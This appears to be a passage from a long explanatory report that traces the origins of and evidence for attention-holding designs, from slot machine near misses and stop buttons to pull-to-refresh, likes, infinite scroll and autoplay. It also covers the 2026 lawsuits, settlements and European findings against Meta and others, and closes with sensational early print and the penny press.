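Much of this began as reasoning about players. Telnaes considered what players thought of big machines and worked out that a small one with hidden odds would sell. Before the board had approved virtual reels, Pike predicted that phantom jackpots would appeal to players.

The public record contains much less testing. Elsinore's trial at the Four Queens took place on a casino floor with real money, but Harrigan's account mentions no comparison machines. Pike, a competitor, suggested at the hearing that phantom symbols might explain why the new machines were doing so well. The board then heard that Elsinore's machines didn't show jackpot symbols disproportionately, so they apparently lacked that feature.

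A casino that judges a machine by its takings can credit the wrong feature. Virtual reels brought bigger advertised prizes, room for more small wins, and near misses all at once, so a casino could see that the machine earned more but not which change was responsible. Skinner had observed that a near miss "costs the owner of the device nothing". If so, a machine with useless near misses earns as much as one without them, and casinos have no financial reason to remove them. Disguised losses are less likely to last if they don't work, because they use up prize money that could have gone into larger wins. Most players in the experiment chose them anyway.

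### Do near misses keep people playing?

Skinner argued that "almost hitting the jack pot" makes another play more likely. When a machine pays well for three bars, he reasoned, the player comes to associate bars with money, so two bars and something else become rewarding in their own right. Later research on learning raised a problem for this explanation. A signal usually has to predict a reward, not just appear alongside one, to become rewarding itself, and on a real slot machine a near miss predicts nothing about the next spin.

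The usual test of whether near misses keep people gambling is to let them play for a while, secretly stop the payouts and count how long they continue. The psychologists Kassinove and Schare did this in 2001 with three groups, who saw near misses on 15%, 30% or 45% of spins. After the wins and near misses stopped, the 30% group played 10.3 more spins on average, while the others played 5.9 and 6.7. Many later writers have cited the study as evidence that a moderate rate of near misses works best. Pisklak and colleagues object that the results varied so much within each group that a few persistent players could have produced the difference. They also find it odd that near misses would keep people playing once there were none left to see.

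In another well-known experiment, by Côté and others in 2003, one group kept getting near misses after the wins had stopped, and that group played longer. But before the wins stopped, every win had come immediately after a near miss. There were 12 near misses and 9 wins, so a near miss meant a 75% chance of winning on the next spin. The players had learned that near misses predict wins, which is not true in a casino.

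Other attempts to find a near-miss effect mostly failed. Reid tried twice in 1986 to repeat an earlier positive result and found no significant effect. Ghezzi and others ran three experiments and found an effect of near-miss frequency in only one, where the most effective frequency was 66%. An analysis of 36 people playing electronic roulette in a real casino found no sign that near misses led them to bet more often or stay longer.

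Pisklak and colleagues then ran their own tests. Pigeons pecked a disc to light up three "reels", and three red lights meant food. When the food stopped, the birds saw extra near misses (red, red, blank) in one phase and extra far misses (blank, red, red) in another. Eight birds averaged 613 pecks with near misses and 784 with far misses. Eight more birds, in a version that showed blue lights instead of blanks, averaged 678 with near misses and 573 with far misses. Neither difference was statistically significant. The students' game had the same design, and near misses made no significant difference among the 178 students who stayed long enough to reach the phase without wins.

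A third pigeon experiment makes these results harder to interpret. The birds learned that one light meant food, and they pecked at it. But after the food stopped, they did not keep working longer when that light appeared on 80% of trials than when it appeared on 20%. This kind of test may therefore miss the effect of a signal that animals clearly respond to. That weakens the studies that found no effect, and leaves little reason to trust the few that found one. Pisklak and colleagues add that near misses could affect which machine people choose or how much they bet.

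Near misses affect how people feel. *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses* (Barton, Yazdani and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 51 studies. In 10 of the 11 that measured skin conductance after near misses, the response was large. Nine reported effects on players' motivation or persistence, although players often rated near misses as less pleasant than ordinary losses. People seem to find near misses irritating and to say that they want another go, but it remains unproven whether they then play more than they otherwise would.

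The stop button is less famous but may have better evidence behind it. It lets the player halt the reels early but has no influence on the result, which the computer has already chosen. *Near-Misses and Stop Buttons in Slot Machine Play* (Dixon, Larche and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment by Ladouceur and Sévigny in which people chose to play twice as many spins when they had a stop button. Dixon and colleagues recruited 132 casino players and found that 13.6% held mistaken beliefs about what the button did, even though Ontario's machines carried notices explaining it.

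### Answers to the five questions

In controlled experiments on what holds attention, unpredictable payouts have the strongest support, from decades of work on animals and people. The stop button has one striking result. The experiments on disguised losses measured liking, arousal and memory, but not how long people chose to play, and the evidence on near misses is contradictory. None of these experiments measured whether players were glad afterwards of the time they spent. The best evidence on that comes from treatment records summarised by Barton and colleagues, which show that machine gamblers reach treatment sooner after they start than other gamblers do. That could also be because vulnerable people prefer machines.

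Much of modern slot machine design was already on record before virtual reels. Mechanical reels produced near misses because makers put more winning symbols on the first two reels than on the third, and Skinner described the effect three decades before virtual reels. *Electronic gaming apparatus* (Lucero, Netley and colleagues, 1980), a patent that ended up with Bally, covered a system for choosing electronically where reels stop. Telnaes added a list of numbers longer than the reel. Virtual reels and clustered blanks were new in form because they gave designers precise control over an existing illusion. Disguised losses were probably new in form too, because they attach the familiar celebration of a win to a losing bet.

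People, not software, proposed all of these features, including any that app makers later borrowed. For some techniques, we know who proposed them and when.

Casino managers, players and regulators all influenced which slot machine designs survived. Managers bought the machines that earned most, and players chose where to sit. Nevada banned Universal's near misses on the payline but allowed clustering, so clustering may have become standard partly because it was legal.

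*Would an informed practitioner have predicted it?* Pike publicly predicted that manufacturers would want phantom jackpots, and he was right. Skinner's prediction that near misses would prolong play has held up much less well. Practitioners could foresee what the industry would adopt without knowing whether it worked. By 1989 nearly every slot machine in Nevada had the feature, but thirty years later psychologists still could not confirm its effect on playing time.

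## Unpredictable rewards in apps: refreshing, likes and notifications

Dragging down a list of messages to refresh it resembles pulling the lever of a slot machine, because in both cases the person waits to see whether a reward appears. App makers may have copied casinos, as critics of social media often infer from this likeness, or they may have arrived at the design independently. Critics may also have drawn the comparison only after the apps had spread. The makers' own explanations help to separate these possibilities, especially explanations they gave before anyone compared their apps to slot machines.

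### Pull-to-refresh

Loren Brichter wrote Tweetie, an iPhone app for reading Twitter. In its first version, users loaded new posts by scrolling to the top of the list and tapping a refresh button, which Brichter had put there because the bar at the top of the screen was already full. For Tweetie 2 he asked himself, "why not just make refreshing part of the scroll gesture itself?" He called the gesture "an obvious extension of a simple idea". MacStories' *Loren Brichter Talks About Pull-To-Refresh Patent and Design Process* summarises the podcast interview in which he told this story.

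Twitter bought Tweetie in April 2010 and applied for a patent on the pull-to-refresh gesture about four months later, with Brichter as the inventor. The summary quoted in iClarified's *Twitter Tries to Patent Pull-to-Refresh* (2012) describes a list, a scroll command and a refresh trigger that appears as the user scrolls, but doesn't mention rewards or habits.

Tweetie's business model also gave Brichter less reason than a casino has to prolong each visit, because customers paid the same price however often they refreshed. According to iMore's *Hall of fame*, the app cost $2.99 and made about $50,000 a day when it topped the App Store's revenue chart in 2009.

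The slot machine comparison became prominent much later. Fortune (2016) discussed an essay by Tristan Harris, a former Google product manager, who argued that apps exploit people's weakness for rewards like those of a slot machine. In CBS News' *What is "brain hacking"?* (2017), Harris said of his phone, "This thing is a slot machine." Brichter's interview came out in March 2012, four years before the essay, so he wasn't defending himself against it. He could have absorbed the idea without noticing, but nothing in his account suggests that he drew on casinos.

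Checking for messages also differs from playing a slot machine in how the rewards arrive. On a slot machine, 60 spins bring ten times as many chances to win as 6 spins. But if three replies come in at random moments during an hour, someone who checks 60 times finds three replies, and so does someone who checks 6 times, only a little later. Psychologists call this a variable-interval schedule, and animals usually respond more slowly on it than on a variable-ratio schedule, where more responses bring more rewards. An app comes closer to a slot machine when every pull produces fresh recommendations. Tweetie's main list held posts from people the user had chosen to follow, so refreshing it more often did not produce more posts.

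### Likes and notifications

Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, said in November 2017 that the people who built apps like Facebook had asked themselves how to consume as much of users' time and attention as possible. He said a like or a comment gave the user "a little dopamine hit". Dopamine is a brain chemical involved in learning about rewards. He added that he, Mark Zuckerberg and Instagram's Kevin Systrom "understood this consciously".

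Parker's remarks are better evidence of the founders' general attitude than of the like button's purpose. He had stepped down as president several years before Facebook introduced the button in 2009, and he was speaking in 2017. He also described a desire for approval, which can be explained without comparing it to gambling.

The like button rewards the person who posted, and its public total also lets everybody compare. Abril (2021), in *Are you ‘frenvious’ on Instagram?*, reported that Instagram and Facebook spent nearly two years testing hidden like counts to reduce the bad feelings that come from comparison. They then moved towards letting users choose. Hiding the total might ease envy but leave the unpredictable reward in place, since a user can still learn that somebody liked a photo.

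There is more documentary evidence about notifications, though much of it comes from one side of a lawsuit. Massachusetts sued Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, alleging that it had designed features to exploit teenagers (Commonwealth of Massachusetts, 2023). The state quotes "Teen Fundamentals", a May 2020 presentation in which Meta stated that "approval and acceptance are huge rewards for teens" and listed likes, comments and notifications among the things that bring teens back. Because the presentation came eleven years after the like button appeared, it is evidence of what Meta had learned by 2020 but little evidence of why anyone built the button.

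An email from December 2015 is better evidence of intent because it predates the feature it discusses. It gave Meta's executives the goal of driving "substantial watch time" through Instagram Live, which launched in 2016. When someone starts a live broadcast, Instagram notifies their followers and urges them to watch before the broadcast ends.

The state further alleges that Meta mixes pleasing notifications with dull ones, such as product updates, so that users crave the next good one. The research it quotes is about teenagers' appetite for rewards. Instagram sends about 40 types of notification, so some would be pleasing and others dull even if nobody had planned the mixture.

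Meta strongly disputes the allegations. Its lawyer argued that the suit would punish the company for "traditional publishing functions", according to The Independent's *Massachusetts court hears arguments in lawsuit*. In August 2026 Meta agreed to a proposed settlement with a group of US states. PBS News reported that Meta would stop push notifications during weekday school hours and limit features such as like counts for children. Meta may have settled for many reasons, so the agreement doesn't establish what the designers intended.

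### *Hooked* and the borrowing from psychology

Some people in the industry openly borrowed from behavioural psychology. Nir Eyal's *Hooked* (2014), a handbook for people who build products, describes a four-step loop. A trigger, such as a notification, prompts the user. The user takes an easy action, such as opening the app, and receives a variable reward. Then the user invests something, such as a photo or a new contact, which gives the app an occasion to send another trigger.

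Eyal took the variable reward from Skinner's work with animals. For the action step he drew on B. J. Fogg, who taught persuasive technology at Stanford University and held that people act when motivation, ability and a prompt occur together. Eyal mentioned slot machines as a familiar example, but his method came from psychology. The investor Andrew Chen similarly adapted Skinner's work on his blog, listing the schedules as ways to reward "the user". He noted that variable-ratio schedules work best on laboratory rats and cited slot machines as a highly addictive case.

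This is documented borrowing, but it came too late to explain the features above. Eyal published five years after Tweetie 2 and the like button, and he used already popular products, including Twitter, as examples. *Hooked* could have influenced what its readers built afterwards, but showing that it did would require a product team's notes or a designer who remembers using the book.

### Schüll's four features

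Schüll, the anthropologist who studied slot machines, argues that four features help to hold people at a screen. KQED's *What Slot Machines and Apps Have in Common* sets them out:

- **Solitude.** A person alone with a device misses the social cues that would prompt them to stop.
- **Bottomlessness.** The material never runs out, so there is no natural place to leave.
- **Speed.** Feedback comes so fast that users lose their sense of where they end and the machine begins.
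- **Teasing.** The device gives people almost what they want.

Schüll was surprised to notice these features in games, streaming services and social media around 2012. KQED describes them as having roots in the gambling industry, but Schüll is more careful in the broadcast. She says gambling "offers a case study of what Big Tech does in a more general way", which doesn't necessarily mean that the features came from gambling.

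On its own, an app's resemblance to a slot machine is weak evidence that its designers copied one, because any device that reveals unknown news on request, even a letterbox, will resemble a slot machine. Better evidence would be a design memo that cited slot machines before a feature launched, a designer who brought the technique from a gambling company, or a casino detail that serves no purpose on a phone. Mapmakers have caught copyists with this last kind of evidence, by drawing a street that doesn't exist and waiting for it to appear on somebody else's map.

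The features Schüll describes also have other plausible explanations. People use phones alone because phones are personal devices, and KQED attributes some of the speed to faster internet connections. App makers had their own reasons for adopting infinite scroll, which removes the end of the page. The claim about teasing depends on whether apps withhold what people want.

### Do likes work as rewards?

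In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) tested whether people respond to likes as animals respond to food. They analysed more than a million posts by 2,039 Instagram users and 2,127 members of three forums on men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening.

One model treats each post as a lever press and describes how long a person waits before the next one. Posting again at once takes effort, but waiting means missing the likes that a new post would have earned. The more likes a person has been getting, the more they miss by waiting, so someone who learns from likes should post sooner when likes are plentiful.

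This model explained the timing of posts better than a model without learning for about 70% of the Instagram users. The gap between their posts was about 18%, or roughly eight hours, shorter when their recent rewards were high. On the forums, the gaps were 8% to 18% shorter. It is uncertain whether the rewards caused the faster posting, since an exciting holiday could bring both more photos and more likes.

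In one experiment, 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted during a 25-minute online session. Each post received 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other, supposedly from other participants. People waited 10.9% longer between posts when they received fewer likes, so the number of likes affected how often they posted.

However, the slot machine comparison is about unpredictability, and the number of likes varied by the same amount in both halves. A direct test would give one group exactly ten likes for every post and another group between zero and twenty. Posting is also a poor measure of attention, since someone can post once a week and scroll for hours every night.

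In *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026) studied 2,696 Twitter users. The best of their seven models combined learning from likes with habit, a tendency to keep posting at one's usual pace whatever the response. It fitted the data better than Lindström's model. The most frequent posters relied more on habit. Likes may have built those habits, but a comparison between different people can't show that. The balance between habit and reward learning did not predict how happy users were, although a general happiness score is a weak guide to whether someone regrets time spent on Twitter.

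### The claim that Instagram holds back likes

In the 2017 CBS programme, Ramsay Brown said that Instagram withheld some likes to deliver them later in a burst. Brown was a co-founder of Dopamine Labs, a Californian start-up that wrote code to reward app users. He said that "some algorithm somewhere" would have predicted the best moment for each user. CBS News approached the biggest technology firms, but none would speak on the record.

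His colleague Matt Mayberry, who ran business development, repeated the claim to the Globe and Mail in January 2018. Quartz reported that he said it was well known in the industry that Instagram drip-fed likes to people who didn't use the app often enough, so that they would be disappointed and check again.

Instagram's co-founder and chief technology officer, Mike Krieger, denied it on Twitter. Day's *Instagram CTO Denies Tactics that Deliberately Exploit Human Psychology* reports that he attributed any delays to caching and replication. A large service keeps copies of its data on many computers, so a like recorded on one takes time to reach the others. Users could then see a burst of likes that nobody had planned.

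The allegation is unproven. Neither Brown nor Mayberry offered documents or measurements to support it, and both worked for a company that sold the practice they were describing. Krieger had an obvious interest in denying the allegation. Massachusetts repeated it in its lawsuit but attributed it to a neuroscience researcher, although the lawsuit quotes internal Meta research at length elsewhere.

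Outsiders could test Mayberry's version by setting up several accounts, opening the app often on some and rarely on others, sending them all likes at recorded times, and noting when each like appeared. If Mayberry's version is right, likes should take longer to appear on the rarely used accounts. Similar delays on all the accounts would fit Krieger's explanation better.

Jonathan Morrow, a neuroscientist and psychiatrist at the University of Michigan, makes the broader claim in the KQED report that apps can identify what users want but show them only something close to it, to keep them searching. KQED cites no evidence for this. The low engagement rates that Narayanan reports suggest a more ordinary explanation, that the software often predicts users' interests incorrectly. Software that ranks posts by predicted engagement would normally put its best prediction near the top. A system that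 optimized the length of a whole session could, in principle, learn to space out the good items, but showing that it had done so would require records of items it ranked highly but delayed.

### Letting software choose the moment

Dopamine Labs wrote code for fitness, financial and other apps. The software looked for the moment when a reward, such as a burst of praise, would have the most effect on a particular user. Brown described the problem as "When should I make you feel a little extra awesome", and the aim was to bring people back for longer.

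People proposed the rewards and set the goal, and the software selected the timing. Its makers designed it to search for moments that would keep people coming back, so nothing it found would be a surfaced exploit in the sense used here. The timing could still be new in how it fit individual users, since Skinner's schedules don't predict whether a particular runner is more likely to return if the app congratulates her after her second run of the week or her third.

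CBS News gave no figures on how well the product worked. A fair trial would compare at least three groups, rewarded at moments the software chose, at random moments or at fixed ones. If the chosen moments worked no better than random ones, the software would have added nothing to the older idea of random rewards, which needs only a random number generator.

Pull-to-refresh spread without any such trial on record. Developers copied it into many iPhone, Mac and Android apps, with good reason, since it saved space and a tap. Anyone who had read Skinner could have predicted that people would check often for messages that arrive unpredictably, whatever gesture they used. Brichter's gesture made each check a little easier. He designed it deliberately, but by his own account he didn't design it to hold anyone's attention.

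## Infinite scroll and autoplay

Infinite scroll loads more material as a reader nears the bottom of a page, so she never has to click through to the next one. Autoplay starts another video when one ends. Both remove a moment at which people used to decide whether to carry on, and in 2026 plaintiffs in the United States and regulators in Europe listed them among the designs that keep young people on their phones. The people who created infinite scroll wanted to spare users tedious clicking, much as Brichter did with pull-to-refresh. Autoplay has a longer history, because broadcasters had been running one programme into the next for decades.

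### Usage logs at Microsoft

In 2005 Hugh Williams, Nick Craswell and Julie Farago worked on image search at MSN Search, the Microsoft search engine that later became Bing. Williams, in *Ideas and Invention (and the story of Bing’s Image Search)*, recalls that they spent a pizza lunch reading logs of what people did in web and image search. Image search engines then showed about 20 pictures on a page. People stayed on the first page for about 75% of web queries but only 43% of image queries. For 75% of image queries they went no further than page eight, so for the other quarter they clicked past about 160 pictures. One person reached page twenty-something before choosing a picture of a chocolate cake.

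A simpler fix would have been to show 100 pictures on a page, and Williams describes an endless page as a small step beyond that. The page actually ended at 1,000 pictures, as many as 50 of the old pages held.

A reader of Williams's blog asked how he knew that users had been "suffering" through their clicks. Williams replied that he no longer remembered the details, but guessed that the team had watched people use the site, then compared how long they took to finish a task and how many gave up. By those measures, a better page lets people leave sooner, which a team aiming for longer sessions would count as a loss. Because he was guessing years later, his answer is weak evidence of what the team measured. The paging figures are better supported because he took them from a patent and a presentation from his time at Microsoft.

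Microsoft applied for the patent on 14 February 2006 and received it four years later. In *Object search ui and dragging object results*, Farago, Williams and colleagues (2010) call going from page to page "slow and tedious". They describe an "infinite-scroll component" that works out how much scrolling space a set of results needs, so that users keep an accurate sense of their place in the list. Users could see how much of the list was left, which most feeds no longer allow.

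The patent names nine inventors but leaves out Craswell, whom Williams credits as an equal partner. It is also limited evidence that infinite scroll was new in itself, because each of its main claims combines the feature with other controls, such as zooming or resizing the pictures. Microsoft had to show only that the combination was new.

The public first saw the feature on 8 March 2006, when Microsoft launched the test version (Charny, 2006, *Microsoft Revs Up New Search Engine*). BetaNews' *Microsoft Debuts Windows Live Search* reported infinite scrolling for images and a "smart scroll" that let people see more results without changing pages. The next day, a Microsoft employee wrote in the company's *Windows Live Search* that reviews seemed mixed and that some people disliked the slowness and the odd behaviour of the scroll bar.

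According to Schwartz in *Google Images Testing "Infinite Scroll" Search Results*, Microsoft dropped infinite scroll from web results that September because it slowed the page too much, but kept it for images. Judging by the logs, most web searchers seem never to have wanted a second page, so they would not have missed it.

### Humanized and the reader's train of thought

Aza Raskin built his version in 2006 at a software company called Humanized. The company's news reader added more articles whenever someone got near the bottom of the page. Raskin later explained his reasoning in Masters of Scale's *I regret it*. He said he had failed as a designer each time he asked users to make a choice they didn't care about, such as clicking "next."

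In July 2006 Raskin wrote in a blog comment that someone had pointed him to Microsoft's version only after Humanized had come up with its own. He thought Microsoft's was poorly made because it replaced the browser's scroll bar with a worse one. If his account is right, two teams had the idea independently within about a year. *The User Condition 02*, a chronology of web interfaces from the Institute of Network Cultures, lists a similar design that came even earlier. In 2005 the designer Bill Scott published a post called "Death to Paging!" about LiveGrid, a table that fetched more rows as the user scrolled.

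Raskin commented on *No more “more” pages?* (Matt, 2006), a post on the design blog Signal v. Noise. The post quotes an argument for the feature by Raskin's colleague Atul Varma, who said that a page break forces people to stop thinking about what they are reading and think about how to get more of it. He added that the break gives them "the opportunity to leave the site", and that they often take it.

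Varma had noticed that people leave at a page break. He recommended infinite scroll because it removes that break, and critics now object to it for the same reason. Varma seems to have had the reader's interests in mind, since Humanized's motto was that a user's train of thought is sacred, but a company that wanted to keep people from leaving could use his observation just as well. So a practitioner had predicted the feature's effect within months of its launch, before social media feeds made it common.

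### From saving clicks to keeping visitors

Microsoft's team, which Matt also quotes, soon reported that most people had never clicked the "next page" link, so the team removed it, and people were now looking at more search results than before. One commenter asked whether that was really the objective. The number of results viewed doesn't show whether people look at more because they find more that is useful, because they can't find what they want, or because nothing prompts them to stop.

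By 2008 retention had become a selling point for infinite scroll. Paul Irish released a plugin that let ordinary websites add it, promising that "users are retained on the site far better". The Institute of Network Cultures thinks the plugin probably helped the technique spread widely. Schwartz reports that Google had already used infinite scroll on a test site from October 2006, and that Amazon's search service gained something similar that month. Raskin says he recommended infinite scroll to Twitter and Google as a more efficient interface.

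Infinite scroll also had a different effect in social media feeds than in search engines. Someone searching for a picture of a cake stops when she finds one, but someone who opens a feed usually has no such goal, so the bottom of the page may have been her only prompt to stop.

The model by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which an impulsive self keeps going after a reflective self has had enough, can be used to estimate how much that prompt helps. In the earlier invented example, a viewer wants ten items on average and nine items in ten hook her, so she watches about nine too many in an endless feed. If the page broke after every tenth item and she asked herself at each break whether she had had enough, her average overshoot would fall to between three and four items. The break requires an extra click whenever she wants more, and Microsoft removed it to save that click.

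Real people may tap through a break without thinking, which would make it less helpful. But the calculation shows how almost the same code can improve a search page and harm the users of a feed.

Raskin came to regret the feature. He says he was thinking about reducing friction and didn't see how a business with an incentive to capture attention would use it. He also estimates that scrolling wastes about half a million lifetimes a month, though he admits he doesn't remember the exact number. At 80 years each, those lifetimes come to about 350 billion hours, or 2.3 hours a day for five billion people. The figure therefore looks like an estimate of nearly all the time the world spends on social media, including time that people were glad to spend.

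### Television's flow and the countdown to the next episode

In the 1950s, the BBC filled the gaps between programmes with short films, the best known of which showed a potter at his wheel. Such gaps were disappearing by 1974, when the critic Raymond Williams published *Television*. He argued that broadcasters had come to plan an evening as one continuous sequence, which he called "flow", rather than as a list of separate programmes. He observed that people who switch on for one programme often find themselves watching the next one and the one after that, and ruefully admit it. His description, written some thirty years before infinite scroll, is close to the definition of an attention exploit.

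American networks shortened the gaps between shows further in the 1990s. NBC, for example, squeezed the closing credits into part of the screen and ran one show straight into the next, so that viewers had less time to pick up the remote.

Broadcast television kept playing until viewers acted to stop it. Video on demand briefly reversed this, because someone who finished an episode on a disc or a streaming service had to choose to watch another. Netflix restored the broadcast pattern in 2012 with a feature that shrank the credits and started the next episode after a countdown. YouTube's "Up Next" autoplay followed in 2015, according to the Institute of Network Cultures.

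Autoplay also improved on network scheduling. A network had to show everyone the same programme at the same time, and a viewer who enjoyed one programme might not be interested in the next. Netflix can offer her the next episode of the series she is watching whenever she finishes one, and YouTube's software chooses the next video for each viewer separately. Autoplay was a new mechanism, and YouTube's version could also suit individual viewers in a way that broadcasts had not, but viewers were drifting from one programme to the next long before streaming.

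As with apps and slot machines, the likeness between autoplay and television scheduling doesn't by itself prove copying. A designer watching people reach for the "next episode" button could have thought of a countdown without knowing how television was scheduled.

### What happens when the feature is off

Netflix lets subscribers turn autoplay off, so researchers can test its effects without the company's help. Schaffner and colleagues (2025) did this with 76 Netflix users in the United States in *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors*. Disabling autoplay significantly reduced participants' daily viewing time and average session length.

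This evidence is better than the evidence for most techniques in earlier sections because the researchers measured how long people watched. Still, the sample was small, and participants could see that autoplay was off, which may have made them think more about their viewing. The experiment also shows only that they watched less, which isn't always what people want. Participants were split on whether autoplay's drawbacks outweighed its benefits, so it may well be an exploit for some viewers and a convenience for others.

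Infinite scroll is harder to test because apps seldom let users switch it off, so researchers have removed whole feeds instead. Lyngs and colleagues (2020), in *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'*, assigned 58 university students to one of three changes to Facebook and logged their use for six weeks. One group lost the news feed, another saw reminders of what they had come to do, and a control group got only a white background. Both the reminders and removing the feed helped students stay on task, though some students without a feed worried about missing information.

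Removing the feed also removes the posts, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from infinite scroll. A cleaner trial would keep every post but split the feed into pages of 20 for half of the users. It would also ask people the next day whether they were glad they had spent the time. Any large platform could easily run this trial. The 2006 report that people viewed more results on Microsoft's new page doesn't isolate the effect of infinite scroll, because the page had also changed in other ways.

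### The documents in the Los Angeles case

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million to a young woman known by her initials, KGM. Hindustan Times' *Meta, YouTube negligence* calls the verdict the first of its kind and reports that the jury assigned 70% of the liability to Meta and 30% to YouTube. KGM said she had become addicted as a minor. Legal Reader's *Judge Refuses New Trial for Meta, Google Case* reports that her lawyers blamed features including endless scrolling, recommendations and notifications.

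Most of the internal documents at the trial came from Meta. The most useful one for judging intent shows that Instagram aimed for 40 minutes of use per person per day in 2023 and planned to raise this target to 46 minutes by 2026. A team working toward such a target would have had a reason to keep a feature that lengthened sessions, whatever its designer had intended. Another document concerned recruiting children early, and argued that success with teenagers depended on attracting them as "tweens".

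According to other documents, Meta's researchers had found that teenagers described their use in "an addict's narrative", wishing they could spend less time on Instagram but unable to stop. An unpublished study of 1,000 teenagers and their parents found that parental controls such as time limits made little measurable difference to compulsive use. One employee called Instagram "like a drug", though that is only one person's opinion.

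The documents that the Hindustan Times describes do not mention infinite scroll or autoplay. They are good evidence that Meta wanted more of people's time and knew that some teenagers regretted giving it. But they don't explain why anyone built these two features, and infinite scroll was already 18 years old when Instagram set its 40-minute target.

In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl denied the companies' motions for a new trial. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported in July that both companies have appealed the verdict.

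### Judging a design apart from its content

Meta argued after the trial that KGM had been addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms themselves, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. The distinction matters because Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

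The argument has some force outside the courtroom too, since people wouldn't scroll for hours through dull posts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people spend 5 minutes on dull posts whether or not the page ends. With gripping posts, they spend 20 minutes if the page ends and 35 if it doesn't. The endless page then adds 15 minutes with gripping posts and nothing with dull ones, so neither the design nor the content alone explains how long people stay.

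Kuhl replied that Section 230 doesn't address companies' design choices, and that the court had repeatedly told jurors not to consider content. CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case* reports that she also wrote that there was "substantial evidence" that Instagram's design features had harmed KGM regardless of the content on the platform.

The invented example supports a more modest version of her reply. A company can add a page break without removing any posts, so the 15 minutes this saves are an effect of the design. Similarly, the Netflix experiment turned off autoplay but left every film and series available. The size of the effect will depend on the material, but researchers can measure it while keeping the material the same.

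This reply works less well for ranking software, which decides what people see, so changing the ranking also changes the content. A California law bars platforms from using algorithmic feeds to deliver content to children without their parents' consent. In August a federal judge again refused to block it and told Meta, Google and TikTok that algorithms which predict what users will find interesting aren't protected speech, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. The judge's view would treat ranking as design in law, but it would still be hard in practice to separate the effects of design from those of content.

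### Settlements and European findings

Meta reached a settlement with most of the US states on 26 August 2026, but news organisations gave different figures for it. PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) gave $17 billion and 47 states, while The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media’s harms* (2026) gave more than $18 billion and 52 attorneys general. Some of the difference may come from how they counted the $5 billion of the payout that, according to The Standard's *What's the latest in US trials*, depends on YouTube, TikTok and Snap reaching similar agreements.

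Meta agreed to limit how teenagers can use Facebook and Instagram. The conditional payment suggests that the parties cared about competition, since teenagers who reach a limit on one app can open another.

A second Los Angeles case might have tested the features more directly. Two teenagers, S.J. and K.D.B., blamed compulsive habits on features including autoplay and infinite scroll (The Korea Times, *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial*, 2026). TikTok and YouTube settled before the trial, and Meta settled with K.D.B., the last plaintiff still suing it, after jury selection had begun. Snap, the only defendant left, settled on 2 November, so the case ended without a verdict (Reuters, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, 2026). News came a week later that a California appeals court had refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts (Curley,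 *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*, 2026).

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In February 2026, the European Commission, which enforces the act, issued preliminary findings against TikTok, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations as parts of an addictive design. It issued preliminary findings against Meta in July and a finding on TikTok's algorithm in November.

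Preliminary findings set out the Commission's case, and the company can respond before any final decision. Because the legal test concerns risk, the Commission doesn't need to prove that the company planned to hold people's attention. A platform can break this law by failing to deal with the effects of a feature that its designers added with good intentions.

### Why a verdict on design leaves the origin open

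A negligence verdict depends on whether a company failed to take reasonable care and whether that failure harmed the plaintiff. A carmaker is liable for a dangerous bumper whether its own engineers or another firm designed it. Likewise, a jury could blame Meta and YouTube for endless scrolling without deciding who invented it, and the 70/30 split divides only the responsibility for one woman's injury.

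People at companies other than Facebook and Twitter proposed infinite scroll, in one case from usage logs and in the other from a principle of interface design. The reasons for adopting it changed over time. Microsoft kept it for image search, where people already wanted to see many pictures, and website owners adopted a plugin that promised to retain visitors. It is much less clear from the public record how Facebook and Twitter tested infinite scroll before adopting it, although any evidence that they were seeking longer sessions would be in those tests.

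People, not software, came up with both features, but software changed what users saw as they kept scrolling. Microsoft's image search results ended at 1,000 pictures and usually showed the best matches first, so each screen gave people a little less reason to continue. A feed that ranks millions of posts for each viewer can put something appealing on the next screen too.

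## Sensational news before the internet

An endless page holds people's attention only if the next item appeals to them. Printers and editors worked on finding appealing items for centuries before anyone built a feed, but they could judge what worked only crudely, by counting the copies they sold and watching what their rivals did.

### Monsters and murders in early print

In 1523 Martin Luther and Philip Melanchthon, leaders of the German Reformation, published a pamphlet that attacked their opponents with eye-catching pictures of two monsters. One was a deformed calf born in Saxony, and the other was a creature with an ass's head that had supposedly turned up dead in the Tiber at Rome. Luther explained the calf as God's judgement on monks, and Melanchthon explained the ass as God's judgement on the pope.

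Writers used murders in much the same way. According to the Wilson Quarterly, a 17th-century Catholic pamphlet used a man's murder of his family to discuss the punishment of sin, while Protestant writers used similar crimes to argue that God's word could redeem the worst sinners. Others used them to win support for the criminal courts that states were setting up. English ballads of the period focused on the criminal and, increasingly, on his motive. Writers drew different lessons from the same kind of crime, which suggests that the murders attracted the buyers, though some buyers may have wanted the sermon too.

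A pamphlet about one crime gave its printer clearer feedback than a newspaper, which mixed many stories together, because the customer was paying for that story alone. Ritchie (2023), in *Why do we read about accidents?*, describes British newspapers of the 1700s as having four pages, few images and no headlines, with London accidents scattered among foreign military reports in no particular order. She compares the effect to a social media feed without the algorithm. She also points out that accident reports attract readers even when the headline gives away what happened, so suspense can't be the whole explanation.

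### The penny press and the moon hoax

Benjamin Day founded the New York Sun in 1833 and sold it for a penny, when most of the city's dailies cost six cents and depended on subscribers. Newsboys bought copies in bulk and resold them on the street, so they earned less on days when the issue was dull. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, some publishers concluded that the masses preferred entertainment to sober politics. The Sun covered sensational trials, police reports and lurid "general interest" stories, some of them partly invented.

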